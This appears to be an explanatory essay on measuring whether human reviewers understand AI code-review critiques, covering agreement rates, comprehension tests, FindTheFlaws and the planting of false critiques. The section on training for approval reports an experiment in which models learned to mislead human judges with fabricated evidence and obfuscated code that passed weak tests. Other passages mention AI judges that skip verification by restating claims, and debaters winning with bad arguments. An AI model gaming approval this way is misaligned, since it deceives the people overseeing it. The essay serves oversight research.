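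NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that avoids some of the problems with surveys. The organisers plan to randomly assign each paper that a participating reviewer handles to one of three conditions: no AI, open-ended use of an AI model, or AI use with more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing the condition, so they can't favour a review for being written without AI. The organisers also log what reviewers ask the AI and what it answers. Researchers could use these logs to check whether a reviewer questioned a criticism or just copied it, which they can't learn from the AAAI-26 survey answers.

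### Liking AI review without keeping up

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Microsoft researchers Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 to study whether AI review makes a reviewer's job more manageable. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said they were faster and 11% said they were slower.

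But developers who used AI for review more often did not find it easier to keep up with pull requests, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI, and they caution that a correlation can't show cause. AI may well have made each review faster while helping colleagues produce many more pull requests. Even so, the survey shows that a tool can be popular without solving the problem that led people to use it.

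Of the same developers, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The developers had useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

In the same study, 45% of the developers who answered the question said that authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time, so an author's silence may not mean that they considered the comment. One interviewee described comments that make no sense, though "superficially it might make sense and people go ahead and change the code", which introduces new problems. Each of those changes would count as a success under OpenAI's measure.

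Most organisations don't collect the data that would reveal such cases. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users, and 24% said it tracks no review measures. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about reviewing.

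### What the rates are good for

An agreement rate can show whether a critic is worth using. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, however many real bugs it finds. They therefore want comments for which this quantity is as high as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer saves time overall if more than about 21% of its comments are correct. If authors act on 52.7% of comments, and most of those are right, the reviewer exceeds that threshold. A manager can decide to keep the tool without knowing how well each author understood the comments.

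The rates can also reveal a bad critic. If authors who normally act on half of the comments suddenly act on a tenth of them after an update, the company should investigate at once. A rise from 1% to 5% in the share of findings marked incorrect would be a similar warning for Anthropic, even if it didn't know how many findings people had judged, as long as people hadn't changed how often they left marks. A high agreement rate is less informative, because a critic can get one by being right or by making mistakes that people don't notice.

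Ratings from daily use can be better than those from a laboratory. Trębacz says the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found this very hard because they were reading other people's code. The author of a pull request knows what the code is for and has to deal with the result.

### When approval becomes the training target

Some companies also use people's reactions to improve their AI reviewers. Anthropic collects the thumbs up and down on each finding and uses the counts to tune its reviewer. Greptile's *Training the Learning System* describes a code reviewer that learns mainly from emoji reactions and written explanations. Kodus counts each suggestion that a team implements as positive feedback, and compares new suggestions with the team's past preferences before showing them. Trębacz says that usage data can provide extra training signals.

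This is reasonable when people react to what is true and useful. But a critic can also raise its approval rate by becoming more convincing, and an older experiment shows how that can happen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then had people judge their answers.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases.

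The researchers couldn't have people judge every answer during training, so they used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, these were two models that predicted people's judgements, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because the students usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

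| Task and stand-in for approval | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers hardly became more correct. People didn't make less effort after training. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote a few more tests for them.

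The models had become better at passing the checks that people made. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied more on their tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

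The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows what can happen, but it doesn't measure how much any current product is affected. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time and judged answers rather than critiques. A company that tunes its critic on user reactions may do so much more gently than Wen and colleagues did, and its users may know the code far better than the students knew the programs.

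Critics could learn similar habits, some of them harmless. Cynthia and colleagues found that suggested code was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved an AI's comment, and that developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. A critic trained on resolved comments would learn to be brief and to offer a ready-made fix. Programmers would probably welcome that, but a ready-made fix also lets them accept a comment without working out what is wrong, and some flaws need a long explanation.

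Training on approval could also discourage a critic's best comments. Suppose a critic makes equal numbers of simple and difficult comments. Of the simple ones, 70% are right and people approve 90%. Of the difficult ones, 90% are right, but people approve only 50% because many take an hour to check. Overall, 80% of the comments are right and people approve 70%. If training on approval teaches the critic to make only simple comments, approval rises to 90% but the share that is right falls to 70%. The critic would also stop making comments like the ones Trębacz at first thought were wrong.

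## Tests that tell understanding from assent

A researcher who wants to find out whether evaluators understand a critique has to give them a task that they can't complete just by agreeing. Six such tasks, in rough order of difficulty, can be used with CriticGPT's comment about the "/safedir" function, which should return only files inside one directory but also returns "/safedir_old/x" and follows a link that leads outside. People can fake any of the six, though some tasks are easier to fake than others.

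### Finding the flaw and explaining it

The easiest test is to hide the critique after the evaluator has judged it, show her the code again and ask her to mark the lines at fault. The sibling-directory problem is in the startswith() check, and the symlink problem is in the abspath() call above it. A computer can compare her marks with the reference lines, and the test takes less than a minute. But CriticGPT named startswith() in its comment, so she could find that line just by remembering the word. Marking the abspath() line is much better evidence that she understood the critique, because the comment didn't name that function.

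Next, the reviewer can explain the flaw in her own words. A grader might give one point for saying that the test only compares characters, so a sibling directory whose name begins with the same characters would pass, and another for saying that the code never checks where a link leads. This takes the reviewer a few minutes, and it takes a grader who knows the flaw a few more.

The usual way to cheat on these tests is to paraphrase the critique. "The prefix check is unsafe because somebody could use a link or a similar directory name" changes most of CriticGPT's words and adds nothing, but a hurried grader might accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists "restating a debater's claim as if it were verification" among the ways AI judges avoid checking. Paraphrasing is less likely to work on a question the critique doesn't answer, such as why the check rejects "/safedir/../etc/passwd".

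Doctors and nurses use a similar test called teach-back, in which patients explain their instructions in their own words and the clinician explains them again if the patient gets them wrong. A patient can pass by repeating "one tablet twice a day", so asking what she would do after missing a dose is a better test of understanding.

### Breaking the code and repairing it

A more demanding test is to ask the reviewer for a path that the function should refuse but doesn't. The researcher runs each answer on a copy of the system that contains a few sibling directories and links, so no grader has to interpret it. For example, the answer "/safedir_old/x" succeeds, while "/home/safedir/x" fails.

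An evaluator can still pass by copying a path from the critique, if it contains one, or by trying paths until something works. On programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in 35–70% of false positives the AI judge had run only the test cases that the debaters supplied. The researcher should give no credit for examples taken from the critique and should limit the number of attempts. Building the test system takes the most work. The method works only for flaws that an input can trigger, so it can't test whether an evaluator understood a complaint that a paper's contribution is minor.

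Telling a good repair from a bad one requires the evaluator to keep both faults in mind. She could see these four repairs and say which of two attacks each one stops:

| Repair | Stops /safedir_old/x | Stops /safedir/link (points to /etc/passwd) |
|---|---|---|
| Put commonpath() where startswith() was, without comparing its result with anything | No | No |
| Add a slash to the safe directory after calling abspath() | Yes | No |
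| Use realpath() instead of abspath() on both paths | No | Yes |
| Use realpath() on both paths, then check that commonpath() returns the safe directory | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who remembers only that CriticGPT recommended commonpath() would answer "yes" throughout the first and last rows and "no" in the others, and would get four of the eight answers right, the average score from guessing. Evaluators could get all eight right by running the code, so they have to take the test on paper. An expert needs perhaps an hour to write the repairs, but any number of evaluators can then use them.

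Asking evaluators to make the repair themselves can be an easier test than it sounds, because a critique often contains the instructions. In *When we Grade Students’ Proofs, Do They Understand our Feedback?*, Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2016) gave eight advanced mathematics students flawed proofs with professors' comments on them. The students explained each comment and then rewrote the proofs.

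In a study by Moore and colleagues, eight students correctly made nearly all the changes a professor had marked on proofs, including many they couldn't explain. One proof began by stating its own conclusion, and the professor had inserted "We want to prove" in front of it. All eight students made that change or an equivalent one, but only two clearly explained the logical problem. Another student said the phrase was just the way to start a proof. Moore and colleagues warn that a teacher who sees only the corrected proofs may think students understand more than they do.

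They also noticed that students could generally explain a comment only if they had been able to spot the problem before reading it. The study covered just eight students and a handful of proofs, so this is only suggestive. If it holds for AI critiques, they mostly convey understanding to people who nearly had it already. A researcher could check by asking evaluators to mark the faulty lines both before and after seeing the critique.

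### The same flaw in other code

An evaluator who understands the sibling problem should recognise it in code that doesn't involve directories. Suppose a company lets people register only if their email address ends with "shop.example". The code checks this with endswith(), so it also accepts addresses ending in "workshop.example". As in the "/safedir" function, the programmer compared characters without checking where a name begins or ends.

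A reviewer who has learnt only that startswith() is dangerous will approve this code. A reviewer who distrusts every text comparison will object to it, but will also object to a correct version that requires the address to end with "@shop.example". The researcher should therefore show both versions and give credit only to reviewers who object to the flawed one and approve the correct one. Someone who guesses will get a quarter of such pairs right, and will get five out of five right about once in a thousand attempts.

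Good pairs take a lot of work to make, because someone has to invent new settings for the same flaw. The pairs also soon stop being useful if evaluators discuss them with each other. A failure is hard to interpret too, because the evaluator may understand the "/safedir" problem but know nothing about email addresses.

### Rejecting a critique that is nearly right

A critique is hardest to reject when its verdict is right but its reason is wrong. A researcher could rewrite CriticGPT's comment to say that startswith() is insecure because a user can escape the directory with ".." steps. That reason is wrong because abspath() removes those steps, but the code is still insecure and the comment's tone is unchanged. Alternatively, the researcher could keep the original comment about similar directory names and attach it to a version of the code where that problem has already been fixed.

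Mixing valid critiques with false ones exposes an evaluator who rejects everything. An evaluator can still pick out the false ones by their style, or reject one for a bad reason, so the researcher should also ask for her reasons.

The closest experiment with people used ratings instead of written objections. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, and showed its ratings and reasons to 12 experts after changing some of the ratings by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any ratings.

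The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted ratings and with 10% of the ratings that the AI had got about right. They caught 55% of the planted ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those that were off by two. They caught 40% of the planted ratings that were too harsh, which are the closest thing here to a false critique. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts use the AI critically and don't accept it wholesale. The gap between 44% and 10% supports that, but the experts still missed more than half of the planted ratings. Some of those misses may be differences of opinion, because the experts often disagreed with each other even before they saw the AI's ratings.

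The experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own score in 21% of judgements where the AI's rating was planted and 17% where it was correct, so there was almost no difference between the two in revisions alone.

A reviewer can also avoid repeating an error without having noticed it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI models acting as judges wrote rulings on cases in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The AI judges adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they named and corrected it only 9% of the time with ordinary instructions, and 25% when the instructions spelled out their obligation. In the other cases, they may have checked the record or just remembered how the real case came out.

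### Comprehension tests for proofs

Mathematics teachers have a similar problem, because students can agree with every line of a proof without understanding it. *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) describes questions that teachers can use to test understanding. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) lists seven kinds. Three are about individual steps: what the terms mean, what role each statement plays and what justifies each claim. The other four require students to summarise the whole proof, divide it into parts, use its method elsewhere and illustrate it with an example.

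Mejia-Ramos and colleagues also worried about students who answer by matching symbols. They suggest giving students a bad version of one step and asking why the proof would then fail. For example, one proof that there are infinitely many "triadic" primes (primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4) starts from a supposedly complete list of them. It multiplies together everything on the list except 3, multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3. The new number must have a triadic prime factor that is not on the list. If the list is 3 and 7, the number is 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, which is itself a triadic prime.

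If the product includes the 3, the number becomes 4 × 3 × 7 + 3 = 87, which is 3 × 29. Since 29 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the only triadic prime factor is 3, which was already on the list. A student who can explain why leaving out the 3 matters has understood the central step. The table of repairs to the "/safedir" function tests evaluators in the same way.

These tests are practical enough to use in teaching. The University of Edinburgh post describes multiple-choice questions of this kind in a third-year course, where the mean score was about 75%. But one kind of question can't stand in for the others. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) compared students who read ordinary proofs with students who read versions organised around the main ideas. The second group was better at picking out a good summary. It did somewhat worse at justifying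 steps, transferring the ideas and applying them to examples, though most of those differences were not statistically significant. A critic that writes clear summaries might likewise improve evaluators' explanations without helping them recognise the same flaw in other code.

### FindTheFlaws

Testing evaluators like this requires work whose flaws are already known. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs, but they used them to test the critic. Researchers could use *FindTheFlaws*, a set of five public datasets, to test evaluators as well. Recchia and colleagues built it because most studies of scalable oversight measure whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and far fewer check whether a judge who rejects flawed work has found the real problem.

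The five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions to hard questions, with experts' notes on where each error is or what is wrong. One covers medical exam questions, one graduate-level science and one university mathematics. The fourth consists of AI-written arguments for and against computer programs. The fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, and experts marked every sentence in it.

Recchia and colleagues also measured how well human experts did on several datasets. The verdict column gives an F1 score, which is 1 for someone who accepts every sound item and no flawed ones.

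| Material | Verdict (F1) | Named the annotated error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, one clinician | 0.55 | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.89 | 60% |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.91 | 59% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.92 | 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence, majority of three clinicians | 0.94 | 85% |

Experts reached good verdicts on law and the arguments about programs, but they often didn't identify the error recorded in the reference notes. Some may have found a different real error or described the same one differently. An AI model assessed whether two descriptions matched, and its results may have been biased towards certain ways of writing.

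The arguments about programs are the most useful for studying critiques, because an argument against a program is a critique of it. About half of the arguments that reached the right verdict had faulty reasoning. When experts had to explain what was wrong with these, their explanations matched the reference only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues report that both people and AI models tended to miss subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. They add that the task may be partly ambiguous, because experts agreed so little on these arguments.

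A researcher could use such arguments as ready-made near-miss critiques. Evaluators would read a program and an argument, judge the argument, and explain any fault in it. The researcher would then compare their explanations with the experts' notes. The researcher could also use the flawed solutions in the other datasets to test whether evaluators can locate a solution's error after reading an AI's critique.

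No published experiment appears to have done this with evaluators using an AI critic. The experts in the table served as a baseline for AI models. In their study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues scored only the freelancers' verdicts and probabilities. The freelancers also summarized their reasoning for each question, and the researchers looked through these roughly 5,000 summaries for common themes. They could also have graded the summaries for whether people who rejected a wrong answer had found what was wrong with it.

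Experts or AI models deliberately introduced many of the errors in the datasets, but an AI system trying to hide a flaw might make quite different ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest adding errors from models trained to avoid detection.

### How many false critiques to plant

The subtraction described earlier, H − F, estimates the share of critiques that evaluators understand from how often they endorse valid critiques (H) and planted false ones (F). With few planted critiques, the estimate is mostly noise. Its standard error is

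√( H·(1 − H)/n₁ + F·(1 − F)/n₂ )

where n₁ is the number of valid critiques and n₂ the number of planted ones. With 900 valid critiques, 100 planted ones and rates of 0.96 and 0.36, the standard error is 0.048. The estimate is therefore 0.60, give or take about 0.10 at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Valid critiques | Planted false critiques | Margin on the estimate of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 25 | ±0.19 |
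| 100 | 100 | ±0.10 |
| 900 | 100 | ±0.10 |
| 900 | 400 | ±0.05 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the planted critiques, so 800 extra valid ones barely reduce it. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted critiques. The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. If ten evaluators each judge the same ten false critiques, the researcher has 100 judgements, but one unusually convincing critique could mislead all ten evaluators, so the true margin is wider.

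Companies could plant false critiques in everyday work, where people behave normally. Airports do something similar by adding artificial images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The screener learns soon after responding that the image was artificial, so nobody has to search the bag for it.

If evaluators endorse 36 out of 100 planted false critiques, programmers may change 36 pieces of correct code. The software should therefore reveal that a critique was planted as soon as the evaluator gives her verdict, before anyone acts on it. Reviewing 100 planted critiques at five minutes each also takes more than eight hours.

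Experts have to write the critiques and make sure that they are false. Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings and discarded 8 of them because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error required outside knowledge.

Evaluators who learn that some critiques are planted may also become too suspicious. If they endorsed 90% of valid critiques instead of 96%, they would reject another 54 out of 900. Running the test on old, finished work avoids this and the damage to live code, but people may check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

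In live work, nobody knows which ordinary critiques are valid. Under the earlier model, subtracting F from the endorsement rate for ordinary critiques gives u·v, the share understood multiplied by the share valid. If evaluators endorse 90% of ordinary critiques and 36% of planted ones, the difference is 0.54. If 90% of the critic's comments are known to be right, dividing by 0.9 gives a u of 0.60. If that share is unknown, 0.54 is a slight underestimate of u.

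### When a correct verdict is enough

There is little need to test whether reviewers understand a critique when something other than their judgment guarantees that the verdict is right. If a critique includes a path that makes the function return a forbidden file, anyone can run the function on that path and confirm that the flaw is real. A company that wants the bug fixed then has little reason to care whether the reviewer could explain it.

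*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system to produce a November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the certificate without following the proof, provided that Lean checked the right statement.

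Aaronson also reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. A certificate can settle whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't supply the ideas behind it, which mathematicians need to use the same method on another problem.

Most critiques have no such certificate. When the reviewer's tick is the only check, nobody can skip asking how she reached her verdict on the grounds that it is correct, because the company is still trying to establish whether it is.

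The main argument in *FindTheFlaws* is that even verdicts known to be right may not show how an evaluator will do on new cases. A judge can reject flawed solutions for the wrong reasons and score well until the problems change. Recchia and colleagues apply this to debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, it may be because the arguments are difficult to judge, or because the debaters have started winning with bad arguments. The second would be much more worrying, since training would then reward the debaters for misleading people. The verdicts look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check whether the flaws the debaters pointed out were real.
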